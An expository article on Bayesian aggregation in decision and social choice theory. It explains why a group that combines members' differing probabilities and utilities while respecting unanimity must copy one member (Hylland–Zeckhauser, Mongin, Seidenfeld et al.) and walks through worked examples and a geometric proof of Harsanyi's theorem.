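# Why combining individual probabilities and utilities leads to a dictator: Hylland's theorem and its analogues

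## What does it mean for a group to have one probability and one utility?

Bayesian aggregation is the part of decision theory and social choice theory that studies how to combine several people's beliefs and values into one set of beliefs and one set of values on which the group can act. The Norwegian economist Aanund Hylland (1949–2025) and the American economist Richard Zeckhauser published its best-known result in 1979. Suppose that the members of a group disagree about both what is likely and what is good, and that the group must prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. If the group must also maximise expected utility, as a textbook rational individual does, it has to adopt a single member's probabilities, and usually that member's values as well.

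Economists routinely treat households, firms and governments as single rational agents, mostly without modelling the people in them. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks whether such an agent could emerge from members who differ.

Suppose Ada and Ben look after a community garden and must agree on what to sow in its one empty bed. What grows will depend on whether the summer is dry or wet. Ada expects a dry summer, while Ben leans towards a wet one. Ada would most like flowers, and Ben vegetables. Both think bare soil is the worst result, and each values the other's favourite halfway between their own favourite and bare soil.

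| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry summer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a wet summer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Utility of flowers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of vegetables | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility of bare soil | 0 | 0 |

The shop sells two seed mixes. The meadow mix gives flowers in a dry summer and vegetables in a wet one. The kitchen mix does the reverse.

### States, outcomes and acts

The statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann supplied the usual terms for such cases in 1963. A *state* is a way the world may turn out, here a dry or a wet summer. An *outcome* is what people get, here flowers, vegetables or bare soil. A *lottery* is a gamble over outcomes with known chances, such as a packet that gives flowers six times in ten and bare soil otherwise. An *act* assigns a lottery to each state. The two seed mixes are simple acts, since each gives one outcome for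 certain in each state.

So the framework has two sorts of uncertainty. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, by JonahS, takes its terms for them from the 1963 paper. A "roulette lottery" has physical chances attached to its prizes, and a "horse lottery" is a gamble for which no such chances are available. Ada and Ben can disagree about the summer but not about a roulette wheel. Roulette lotteries also make the proofs much shorter, because a coin toss between any two acts is itself an act, so there is always a continuous range of acts between them.

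Write pᵢ(s) for member i's probability of state s, uᵢ for that member's utility, and f(s) for what act f gives in state s. The *subjective expected utility* (SEU) of f is then

SEUᵢ(f) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(f(s)),

where the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. A person who maximises SEU prefers whichever act has the higher number. For Ada the meadow mix comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the kitchen mix to 0.6. For Ben the figures are 0.8 and 0.7. Both would rather sow the meadow mix.

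People don't need to have these numbers in mind. Anscombe and Aumann proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, some probability and some utility reproduce those preferences through the formula. Some of these axioms are the standard ones for choice among lotteries. For example, the ranking must be complete and transitive, and mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion must not change how they rank. Another axiom requires that the person is not indifferent between all acts, and one about states needs more care.

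### What preferences settle, and what they leave open

Preferences determine a person's utilities except for their scale and zero point. If we multiply Ada's utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 by twenty and add ten, we get 30, 20 and 10. Every SEU changes in the same way, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different degree sizes and zero points but rank days by warmth in the same order. The relative spacing of the utilities also stays the same. On any scale, vegetables lie halfway between bare soil and flowers for Ada, and we can check this by offering her a choice between vegetables for certain and a coin toss between the other two, to which she will be indifferent.

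So the 1 in Ada's column and the 1 in Ben's do not mean that their wishes are equally strong. Dietrich, like the table, sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this is a convention. Adding Ada's utility to Ben's requires choosing how much a unit of hers counts relative to a unit of his, and their preferences between acts don't determine that.

Probability looks easier to pin down. Suppose Ada can have a bed that gives flowers if the summer is dry and bare soil if it is wet, or a lottery between flowers and bare soil with the same chance of flowers in either summer. She finds the two equally good when that chance is 0.8. The difference in utility between flowers and bare soil appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so 0.8 is her probability of a dry summer.

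The cancelling works only if flowers are worth as much to her in a dry summer as in a wet one. Economists call this *state-independent utility*: the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Without it, choices no longer determine a probability. Suppose a third gardener, Cleo, thinks a dry summer as likely as a wet one, but everything in the garden matters four times as much to her when it is dry. Her utilities are Ada's multiplied by 1.6 for the dry summer and by 0.4 for the wet one. Cleo's SEU for the meadow mix is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as Ada's, and the two agree on every other act as well. An observer could not tell from their choices which of them gives a dry summer probability 0.8 and which gives it 0.5. In general, if utility may vary with the state, one can replace the probability p with almost any other probability q and keep every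 SEU the same by multiplying the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s).

Anscombe and Aumann's axiom requires a person to rank lotteries in the same way whichever state she imagines herself to be in, leaving aside states she considers impossible. If it holds, her preferences can be represented with one utility for all states, and only one probability fits a representation of that kind. But Cleo satisfies the axiom too, since she ranks flowers, vegetables and bare soil in the same order, with the same spacing, in both summers. Ada's probability is therefore unique partly because we chose to describe her with one utility for both summers instead of with Cleo's utilities. Philippe Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, accepts for this reason that choosing a state-independent utility is to some extent question-begging. The axiom itself is also sometimes implausible. In the standard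 example, the states are "the agent lives" and "the agent dies", and the value of money presumably differs between them.

A group, given the index 0, has one probability and one utility when its ranking of acts fits the SEU formula for some p₀ and some u₀. This doesn't require a group mind, and the "group" need not even be a collective. In Mongin's own example, index 0 stands for an insurer who is thinking of selling a new policy and consults a panel of experts. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit anyone's probabilities, so he asks the experts which versions of the policy they prefer and tries to build his own ranking from theirs.

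### Respect for unanimity

So far nothing ties the group's ranking to those of its members. The Pareto conditions, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, do this by requiring the group to follow its members where they agree. The conditions differ in how much the members must agree before the group has to follow them.

- *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two acts, so is the group. Suppose one packet gives flowers with chance 0.1 in a dry summer and 0.6 in a wet one, and another gives vegetables with chance 0.5 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. Ada and Ben both value both packets at 0.2, so the committee must be indifferent too.
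- *Semi-strong Pareto*: if every member finds f at least as good as g, so does the group. Ada is indifferent between vegetables for certain and an even chance of flowers or bare soil, and Ben prefers the vegetables. The committee must find the vegetables at least as good.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every member strictly prefers f to g, so does the group. Both members prefer the meadow mix to the kitchen mix, so the committee must prefer it.
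- *Strong Pareto*: semi-strong Pareto holds, and the group strictly prefers f if at least one member does and nobody prefers g. In the choice between the certain vegetables and the even chance of flowers, the committee must now strictly prefer the vegetables, since Ben does and Ada has no objection.

In the third example, Ada likes the meadow mix because she expects it to produce flowers, and Ben likes it because he expects it to produce vegetables. The conditions depend only on people's preferences, not on their reasons for them.

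Semi-strong Pareto implies Pareto indifference, because it applies in both directions when everyone is indifferent between two acts. Weak Pareto applies only when every member has a strict preference, but for SEU maximisers it is hardly weaker than semi-strong Pareto. Mongin shows that it implies semi-strong Pareto whenever there are two acts, h and k, such that everyone strictly prefers h to k. If every member finds f at least as good as g, we can mix a small chance of h into f and the same chance of k into g. Every member then strictly prefers the first mixture, so by weak Pareto the group does too. As that chance shrinks to zero, the group's expected utilities change continuously, so the group cannot rank f below g.

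### Three kinds of dictator

Member i is a *probability dictator* if p₀ = pᵢ. Ada is one if the committee puts the chance of a dry summer at 0.8, whatever utility it gives flowers. A *utility dictator* is a member whose utility is also the group's, up to scale and zero point. Ada is one if the committee's utility for vegetables is halfway between its utilities for bare soil and flowers, whatever weather it expects. A member who is both is an *overall dictator*. If Ada is one, the committee ranks every pair of acts as she does.

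Mongin also describes an inverse dictator, a member whose utility the group adopts with the sign reversed, so that the group most prefers what that member least prefers. Pareto indifference alone does not rule this out, because reversing a ranking preserves its ties. The other Pareto conditions rule it out in the cases that matter here.

Ada is an overall dictator if the committee's ranking coincides with hers, so she can be one without forcing anyone or even knowing it. A committee with a dictator can still violate some conditions. If it copies Ada, it is indifferent, as she is, between the certain vegetables and the even chance of flowers. This violates strong Pareto, because Ben is not indifferent.

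The word "dictator" comes from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem about rankings of social alternatives, where it has a stronger meaning. A *profile* is one list of everybody's probabilities and utilities, such as the table for Ada and Ben. A *single-profile* theorem is about one profile and one group ranking, and establishes what that ranking must look like. A *multi-profile* theorem is about a rule that yields a group ranking for every profile in some range, so it can also include conditions on how the rankings for different profiles relate to each other. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, compare the two notions of dictator. Arrow's dictator is one person whose strict preferences the group follows in every profile. A single-profile dictator is a person whom the group follows in that profile, and who might have no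 influence in another.

If the garden committee always adopts the whole ranking of whichever member thinks a dry summer more likely, then Ada is the overall dictator with the probabilities in the table. If Ben hears a long-range forecast and raises his probability from 0.4 to 0.9, he becomes the overall dictator. Except when their probabilities are equal, every profile has an overall dictator, but neither member is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and the rule treats the two alike.

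Although its conclusion is weaker, the single-profile approach needs no assumption about what the group would do if its members had different beliefs or preferences. Paul Samuelson had objected to Arrow that welfare economics needs a social ranking for only one profile, the actual one. In 1976 other economists answered with single-profile versions of Arrow's theorem. These relied on a condition called neutrality, which says roughly that if every member ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group must do so too. Samuelson complained that this all but assumed the dictator. Fleurbaey and Mongin largely agree with him about neutrality, though they think the dispute over the number of profiles was a distraction. The single-profile theorems about beliefs and utilities are less open to his complaint because they assume the SEU formula and a Pareto condition instead of neutrality.

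The literature on group beliefs contains both kinds of theorem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, study procedures, which have to work for many profiles, and use "dictatorial" to describe a procedure. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, treats aggregation as a single-profile exercise throughout. Dietrich returns to many profiles because he wants to know how a group should respond to new information, which changes the profile.

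Ada and Ben have different probabilities, and neither one's utility is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. Mongin proves that for any single profile like this, a two-person group that maximises SEU satisfies weak Pareto only if one member is an overall dictator, and that no such group satisfies strong Pareto. Under weak Pareto, the committee must therefore rank all acts as Ada does or all acts as Ben does. With three or more members, the conclusion needs stronger assumptions about how much they differ. The proof builds on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group respects its members' unanimous preferences, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

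"Hylland's theorem" can mean the 1979 result, though economists usually cite that one under both authors' names. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) uses the name for a voting theorem that Hylland proved alone in 1980, in an unpublished manuscript still cited in later work such as *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025). The theorem covers voting rules whose result may be a lottery over three or more alternatives. If no voter can gain by misreporting their utilities, and an alternative that is everyone's favourite is certain to win, then the rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favourite. Voters in the 1980 theorem differ only in their utilities and all accept the same probabilities.

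## Why can the group not just average the probabilities and the utilities?

Averaging both the probabilities and the utilities can make the group violate weak Pareto. In the garden committee, Ada gives a dry summer probability 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the average is 0.6. Their average utilities are 0.75 for flowers, 0.75 for vegetables and 0 for bare soil. Each seed mix yields either flowers or vegetables in every summer, so a committee using these averages is indifferent between the two mixes, even though Ada and Ben both strictly prefer the meadow mix.

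The failure here might come from the conventional 0-to-1 scales, since a committee that gave Ada's utilities slightly more weight than Ben's would value flowers above vegetables and choose the meadow mix. The garden example therefore doesn't show that every kind of averaging fails. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish gave a more general argument in their 1989 article *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*.

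Their example has two people, Dick and Jane, one uncertain event E, and three prizes. Dick and Jane agree on which prizes are worst and best, and assign them utilities of 0 and 1. Dick gives E probability 0.1 and the middle prize, r, utility 0.1. Jane gives E probability 0.3 and r utility 0.4. They compare two acts, F and G, in which any remaining probability goes to the worst prize.

| | If E happens | If E does not happen |
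|---|---|---|
| F | r with chance 0.8 | best prize with chance 0.05 |
| G | best prize with chance 0.21 | best prize with chance 0.01, r with chance 0.2 |

For Dick, F is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.053, and G is worth 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.048. The same calculations give the following values for Jane and for an imaginary member whose probabilities and utilities are the averages of Dick's and Jane's.

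| | Probability of E | Utility of r | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Averaged member | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Dick and Jane both prefer F. The averaged member prefers G, and by twice the margin.

The error arises because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. The first part of F, a chance of r if E happens, is worth 0.8 times the probability of E times the utility of r. The product of that probability and utility is 0.01 for Dick and 0.12 for Jane, which averages to 0.065. Averaging the probabilities and the utilities before multiplying gives only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Jane both expects E more and likes r more, and averaging the two separately loses this connection. The gap remains with unequal weights: if Jane's numbers get weight w and Dick's get 1 − w, the product of the averages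 is less than the average of the products by 0.06 × w(1 − w), which is zero only when w is 0 or 1.

### Ruling out every other compromise

A group could still weight the probabilities one way and the utilities another, or use some rule that isn't an average at all. To cover all these rules, let P be the group's probability of E and U its utility for r, and see which values of P and U are consistent with the preferences that Dick and Jane share. Both strictly prefer the best prize to the worst. By weak Pareto the group does too, so we can set its utilities for those prizes at 1 and 0 as well.

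Simple bets put limits on P and U. Dick and Jane both prefer a bet that pays the best prize if E happens over a lottery that pays it with chance 0.09, since both think E is more likely than that. The group must therefore give E a probability above 0.09. The same holds for every chance below 0.1, so P is at least 0.1. Both prefer the lottery when its chance is above 0.3, so P is at most 0.3. In the same way, comparing r for certain with lotteries between the best and worst prizes shows that U lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If we plot P against U, the group's view must lie in a box with Dick at the lower left corner and Jane at the upper right.

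F and G supply the remaining constraint. For any P and U, the value of F minus the value of G is

0.8PU + 0.05(1 − P) − 0.21P − (1 − P)(0.01 + 0.2U),

which simplifies to

(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.01.

The product is (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015 for Dick and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for Jane, so each prefers F by 0.005. Weak Pareto requires the group to prefer F too, so the group's product must be greater than 0.01.

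We can tighten this bound by adding to G a small chance d of the best prize, whether or not E happens. As long as d is below 0.005, Dick and Jane still both prefer F, and the group must agree with them, so (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) must exceed 0.01 + d. Since this holds for every such d, the product must be at least 0.015.

But inside the box, P is never more than 0.1 from 0.2, and U is never more than 0.15 from 0.25. The product can reach 0.015 only if both are at their maximum distance in the same direction, which happens only at the corners (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), Dick's and Jane's own values. At the other two corners, where the product is −0.015, the group takes its probability from one of them and its utility from the other. A group with Dick's probability and Jane's utility prefers G by 0.025, a larger error than the averaged member's.

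In the plot, the points where the product equals 0.015 form a hyperbola with two branches. The allowed region lies on the side of each branch away from the centre of the box. One branch touches the box only at Dick's corner and the other only at Jane's.

The same problem arises for any two people who differ about both E and r. With one event and three prizes, the difference in value between two acts always has the form a + bP + cU + dPU, and by choosing the chances we can obtain any coefficients we like, up to a common scaling. So we can find two acts whose difference in value has the same sign as (P − p̄)(U − ū) − k, where k is a constant and p̄ and ū are the midpoints between the two people's numbers. If the person who thinks E more likely likes r less, the product is negative for both people, and the same argument works with F and G swapped.

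With many events and prizes, we apply the argument to one event and one prize at a time. Suppose the group has Dick's probability for some event E and his utility for some prize r. If we pair r with another event on which Dick and Jane disagree, the group must again take both numbers from the same person. It already has Dick's utility for r, so it must also have his probability for the new event. Pairing E with other prizes gives the same result for utilities. Wherever Dick and Jane agree, the box has no width, so the group must agree with them. The group therefore has all of Dick's probabilities and utilities.

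### What survives under each Pareto condition

*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 1995) restates the result as Theorem 1. The theorem concerns two people who rank acts by SEU with different probabilities and different utilities, but who agree on the strict order of at least one pair of prizes. As in Mongin's two-person result, a group that also ranks acts by SEU must adopt one of the two people's rankings under weak Pareto, and no SEU ranking is possible under strong Pareto. The theorem is meant for differences that remain after the two have talked, since discussion might change either person's views.

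Strong Pareto includes weak Pareto, so the group can only copy Dick or copy Jane, and each option fails for the same reason that copying Ada did in the garden example. Strong Pareto requires the group to strictly prefer an option if one person strictly prefers it and the other is indifferent. Dick is indifferent between a bet that pays the best prize if E happens and a lottery that pays it with chance 0.1, while Jane strictly prefers the bet. A group that copies Dick is therefore indifferent when it should prefer the bet. If the group copies Jane instead, we raise the lottery's chance to 0.3. Jane is then indifferent and Dick strictly prefers the lottery, so the group is indifferent when it should prefer the lottery.

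Compromise is much easier when people differ only in their probabilities or only in their utilities. In *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997), a reply to the 1989 article, the philosopher Isaac Levi says that if Dick and Jane share a probability but differ in utility, the group may adopt any weighted average of their utilities. If they share a utility but differ in probability, it may adopt any weighted average of their probabilities. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because averaging before multiplying gives the same answer as averaging afterwards when one factor is the same for both people.

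In either of those cases the permitted views form a *convex* set, which contains every point between any two of its members. When Dick and Jane differ in both respects, the set contains only two points. Seidenfeld and colleagues wanted a theory of people with incomplete preferences, who might be described by a set of probability–utility pairs instead of a single pair. They needed a different method of proof because the usual proofs in expected utility theory rely on convex sets.

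The theorem also assumes state-independent utility. Without that assumption, choices don't reveal a probability, as in Cleo's case. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the three let utilities vary with the state, provided something still identifies them, and report that two people can then have a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

### People with exactly opposed tastes

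The assumption that Dick and Jane rank some pair of prizes in the same order is weak. Even if Jane ranks all the prizes in the reverse of Dick's order, they will rank some pair of lotteries the same way unless her utility is a negative multiple of his plus a constant. That pair can replace the best and worst prizes in the proof.

Exact opposition is an exception, though an odd one. Suppose the only question is whether the household gets a dog, which Dick wants and Jane does not, and that they still give E probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. They disagree about every lottery, but can still agree about acts that depend on E. For example, both prefer a plan that brings the dog unless E happens to a lottery that brings it with chance 0.8. Dick prefers the plan because he thinks it raises the chance of a dog to 0.9, and Jane prefers it because she thinks it lowers the chance to 0.7.

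Dick and Jane also both prefer the plan to every lottery with a chance between 0.7 and 0.9, so the household must too. If the household wants a dog, it must think the plan has at least a 0.9 probability of bringing one, so it must give E a probability of at most 0.1. If it doesn't want a dog, it must give E a probability of at least 0.3. Any probability within these ranges respects all the preferences that Dick and Jane share.

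A household that wants the dog and gives E probability 0.05 even satisfies strong Pareto. Up to a constant, the value it puts on any act is 1.25 times Dick's plus 0.25 times Jane's, so it rises whenever one of them gains and the other doesn't lose. But this isn't much of a compromise, because the household has adopted Dick's tastes completely and its probability for E is further from Jane's than Dick's is.

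If Dick and Jane also gave E the same probability, they would have no strict preference in common, and weak Pareto would not constrain the household's preferences. Kadane (1985) had earlier characterised this kind of complete opposition between two players in *Opposition of Interest in Subjective Bayesian Theory*. Under such opposition, if one player's preferences fit a single probability and utility, the other's must too.

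### Adding a third person

Goodman extended the question to three people in a 1988 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon. Adding a third person can make a compromise possible, because the group then has fewer shared preferences to respect.

Let Sally join Dick and Jane. She gives E probability 0.4 and values r at 0.3. The group can now give E probability 0.34 and value r at 0.34, which is nobody's view. To check this, give Jane and Sally weight 0.48 each and Dick weight 0.04:

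- The weighted average of their probabilities is 0.48 × 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- The weighted average of their utilities for r is 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- The weighted average of their products is 0.48 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.1156, which is exactly 0.34 × 0.34.

The third line failed for Dick and Jane. Here the value of any act depends only on P, U and PU, so the group's value for every act is the weighted average of the three members' values. If all three prefer one act to another, so does the group. Because all the weights are positive, the group's preferences also satisfy strong Pareto.

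Jane and Sally could not have reached this view without Dick, since Theorem 1 applies to them as it does to Dick and Jane. Dick's small weight makes up the difference between the average of Jane and Sally's products and the product of their averages. The possible compromises form a curve from Jane's view to Sally's, and (0.34, 0.34) lies on it.

Adding a third person does not always make a compromise possible. With one event, three prizes and no ties, it depends on how the members rank by probability for E and by utility for r. If the two rankings match or are exact opposites, only the three members' own views satisfy weak Pareto. If Sally's utility for r were 0.6, she would rank first on both, with Jane second and Dick third, and no compromise would be possible. With her utility at 0.3, a compromise is possible because the order is mixed: Sally has the highest probability for E, Jane has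 the highest utility for r, and Dick is last on both.

The example also depends on having only three prizes. Sally's utility is one third of Dick's plus two thirds of Jane's, and with three prizes, one of three members' utilities is always a similar combination of the others. With more prizes, the three utilities can be affinely independent. If they are, and the members' probabilities also differ, the group must again adopt a single member's view.

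## Why does respect for unanimity force a weighted sum of expected utilities?

The compromise between Dick, Jane and Sally valued every act at 0.04 times Dick's value plus 0.48 times Jane's and 0.48 times Sally's. The household that wanted a dog also used a weighted sum, with 1.25 for Dick and 0.25 for Jane. Every group that respects unanimity works like this. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group satisfies semi-strong Pareto, then there are weights a₁, …, aₙ, none of them negative, and a constant b such that

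U₀(f) = a₁U₁(f) + … + aₙUₙ(f) + b

for every act f, where Uᵢ(f) is member i's SEU for f.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the values add up with an example about dividing fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A fair coin decides who gets what in each of two lotteries. The first gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives both a coconut on tails. The second gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so if they care only about their own fruit, both are indifferent between the lotteries. By Pareto indifference, the group is too. If we set the group's utility for two coconuts at 0, its utility for pleasing both people must therefore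 equal its utility for pleasing only Ann plus its utility for pleasing only Bob.

Ada and Ben, however, share one garden bed, so we can't please them separately. The general proof doesn't need separate goods.

### The proof

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove the theorem geometrically. They represent each act as a point whose coordinates are the group's value for the act, followed by each person's. The meadow mix becomes (U₀, 0.9, 0.8), where U₀ is the committee's value for it. A packet that gives the meadow mix or bare soil on the toss of a coin has half the meadow mix's value for each person, so its point lies halfway between the points for the meadow mix and bare soil. In general, the points for mixtures of f and g fill the line segment between the points for f and g, so the set of all points is convex. The proof needs only one property of expected utility,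 which is that everyone, including the group, values a mixture at the average of its parts' values, weighted by their chances. People don't have to agree about the summer for this to hold.

Subtracting the point for g from the point for f gives a list z = (z₀, z₁, …, zₙ) of what the group and each member gain from switching from g to f. The set V of all such lists, their multiples and their sums is a *linear subspace*, which means a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin.

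Some points of V are too far from the origin to be the gains from any actual switch, but each is a scaled-up copy of one that is. Take a sum c₁z¹ + … + cₘzᵐ, where each zʲ lists the gains from switching from some act gʲ to some act fʲ. If a coefficient is negative, we can make it positive by replacing zʲ with the gains from switching back. Dividing by the total of the coefficients then gives a weighted average, which lists the gains from a single switch, from the mixture of the g's with those weights to the same mixture of the f's. So any pattern of signs (plus, minus or zero) that occurs in V also occurs for some pair of acts.

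Under semi-strong Pareto, any switch that leaves the group worse off also leaves some member worse off. So V has no point with z₀ below 0 and all the members' coordinates at least 0.

Let A be the set of points where z₀ is at most −1 and every member's coordinate is at least 0. A and V share no points, and each is defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Two such sets always lie on opposite sides of some flat boundary that touches at most one of them. So there are numbers v₀, v₁, …, vₙ such that the sum v·z = v₀z₀ + v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ is larger at every point of A than at any point of V.

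- On V, v·z is always 0. If it were 5 at some point, it would be 5,000 at the point a thousand times as far out, which is also in V, and it would eventually exceed its value at some point of A. If it were −5, it would be 5 at the opposite point. So v·z is positive everywhere on A.
- The point with −1 for the group and 0 for every member is in A. So −v₀ is positive, and v₀ is negative.
- The point with −1 for the group, t for member i and 0 for everyone else is in A for every positive t. So −v₀ + t·vᵢ is positive however large t is, which means that vᵢ cannot be negative.

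Let aᵢ = vᵢ/(−v₀), which is never negative. Since v·z = 0 on V, we have z₀ = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ, so the group's gain from any switch is the weighted sum of its members' gains. Comparing every act with one fixed act g gives the formula for U₀, with b equal to U₀(g) minus the weighted sum of the members' values for g.

This step is Farkas' lemma. Without the gap, v₀ could be 0, and the equation would then relate the members' values to each other but not to the group's. The converse of the theorem holds because a sum of the members' values with non-negative weights cannot fall when none of those values falls.

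### The picture for two members

With Ada and Ben we can draw V in three dimensions, with Ada's gain running east, Ben's gain running north, and the committee's gain as the height above the floor. Any combination of gains for Ada and Ben is possible in V, since flowers and vegetables are good for them in different proportions. If two points of V lay above the same spot on the floor, their difference would lie straight above or below the origin, and the committee would care about a switch that left both members indifferent. Pareto indifference rules this out, so V is a plane with exactly one height above each spot on the floor. Ada's weight is the plane's rise per unit travelled east, and Ben's is its rise per unit travelled north. Semi-strong Pareto adds that the plane never dips below the floor in the north-east quarter, where neither member loses, so neither weight is negative.

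The sheet's two slopes are the weights on Ada's and Ben's utilities, so a few of the committee's values fix all the others. Suppose the committee values bare soil at 0, flowers at 0.8 and vegetables at 0.7. The weights must be 0.6 for Ada and 0.4 for Ben, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The committee must then value the meadow mix at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

We can check this with two gambles. An even chance of the meadow mix or bare soil is worth 0.45 to Ada and 0.4 to Ben. A lottery that gives flowers with probability 1/3, vegetables with probability 7/30, and bare soil otherwise is worth the same to each of them. By Pareto indifference, the committee must value the two gambles equally. It values the second at 0.8/3 + 0.7 × 7/30 = 0.43, so it must value the meadow mix at twice that, 0.86.

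### What each Pareto condition adds

De Meyer and Mongin give the signs of the weights for each condition.

| Condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any sign |
| Semi-strong Pareto | None negative |
| Strong Pareto | All positive, for at least one choice of weights |
| Weak Pareto, if there are two acts that everyone ranks strictly the same way | None negative, at least one positive |

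Pareto indifference alone forces a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative. For example, a committee that values each act at Ada's value minus half of Ben's satisfies the condition. Yet it values both vegetables and bare soil at 0, although Ada and Ben both prefer the vegetables. Stronger conditions are needed only to exclude such weights.

Under semi-strong Pareto a weight can be 0, so the committee can copy Ada by giving her weight 1 and Ben weight 0. Strong Pareto rules this out. Ada is indifferent between vegetables for certain and an even chance of flowers or bare soil, so the committee's gain from choosing the vegetables is 0.75 times Ben's weight. Strong Pareto requires this gain to be positive, so Ben's weight must be positive.

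This argument needs a pair of acts between which Ben has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, prove that every member has such a pair exactly when no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The weights are unique under exactly the same condition.

Suppose Ada's sister, who ranks all acts exactly as Ada does and uses the same scale, joins the committee. Weights of 0.3 for each sister now give the same values as 0.6 and 0, or 0.9 and −0.3. Coulhon and Mongin thought that when utilities overlap like this, strong Pareto might not guarantee a list of weights that are all positive. De Meyer and Mongin later proved that it does, though other lists that give the same values may include zero or negative weights.

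Weak Pareto needs the extra assumption in the table, which Mongin calls *minimum agreement*. Without it, weak Pareto may not constrain the group at all. For example, if Dick and Jane have the same probabilities but opposite wishes about the dog, their household could choose acts by the colour of the front door, which neither cares about. There is still an equation, but it only relates Dick's and Jane's values, which add up to a constant.

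Adding Pareto indifference stops the household from caring about the door. But the household can still reverse one member's preferences if the other member is indifferent between all acts, because weak Pareto then never applies.

If everyone strictly prefers one act to another, weak Pareto implies semi-strong Pareto by the mixing argument given earlier, so no weight needs to be negative. At least one weight is positive because the group must also strictly prefer the first act. Mongin also shows that minimum agreement follows whenever each member has a pair of acts between which only that member has a strict preference. Everyone then strictly prefers an equal chance of each member's preferred act to an equal chance of each member's less preferred one.

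### Harsanyi's theorem and the repair of its proof

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem was about lotteries with known chances, so the individuals could disagree only about values. He wanted a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare, and his "group" was an observer judging options from a moral standpoint. He assumed Pareto indifference, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that he suggested, in a footnote, a stronger condition to exclude negative weights.

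Harsanyi's theorem is correct, but his proof had faults. Pareto indifference requires the group to value two options equally if every member does, so the group's utility is some function F of its members' utilities. Harsanyi tried to show that F is linear, partly by multiplying the members' utilities by negative numbers. According to Coulhon and Mongin, his 1977 version goes wrong at this step. If the members' utilities are 0.5 and 0.5, multiplying by −1 gives −0.5 and −0.5, and there may be no option with those values. There is none in the garden example, because both members value bare soil at 0 and nothing is worse than bare soil.

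Coulhon and Mongin solve this problem by moving the zero point to the interior of the set of possible utilities. Small steps either way along any direction in which the set extends then stay inside it, so F can be extended from there to a linear function. The proof from differences avoids the problem because every switch between acts has a reverse.

As d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Harsanyi also assumed, without saying so, that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem holds without this assumption. Michael Resnik nevertheless published an alleged counterexample in 1983, and also objected that the proof took for granted a lottery with special properties. Coulhon and Mongin reply that simple facts about convex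 sets can justify the use of such lotteries afterwards.

Later proofs differ mainly in how general they are. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, gave a short proof using a separating hyperplane, the flat boundary used above. Stephen Selinger's 1986 proof covered lotteries over finitely many outcomes, and Peter Hammond published another proof in 1992. De Meyer and Mongin's theorem requires only a convex set of points, so it also covers functions that aren't utilities. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list thirteen extensions and variations published between 1979 and 2005.

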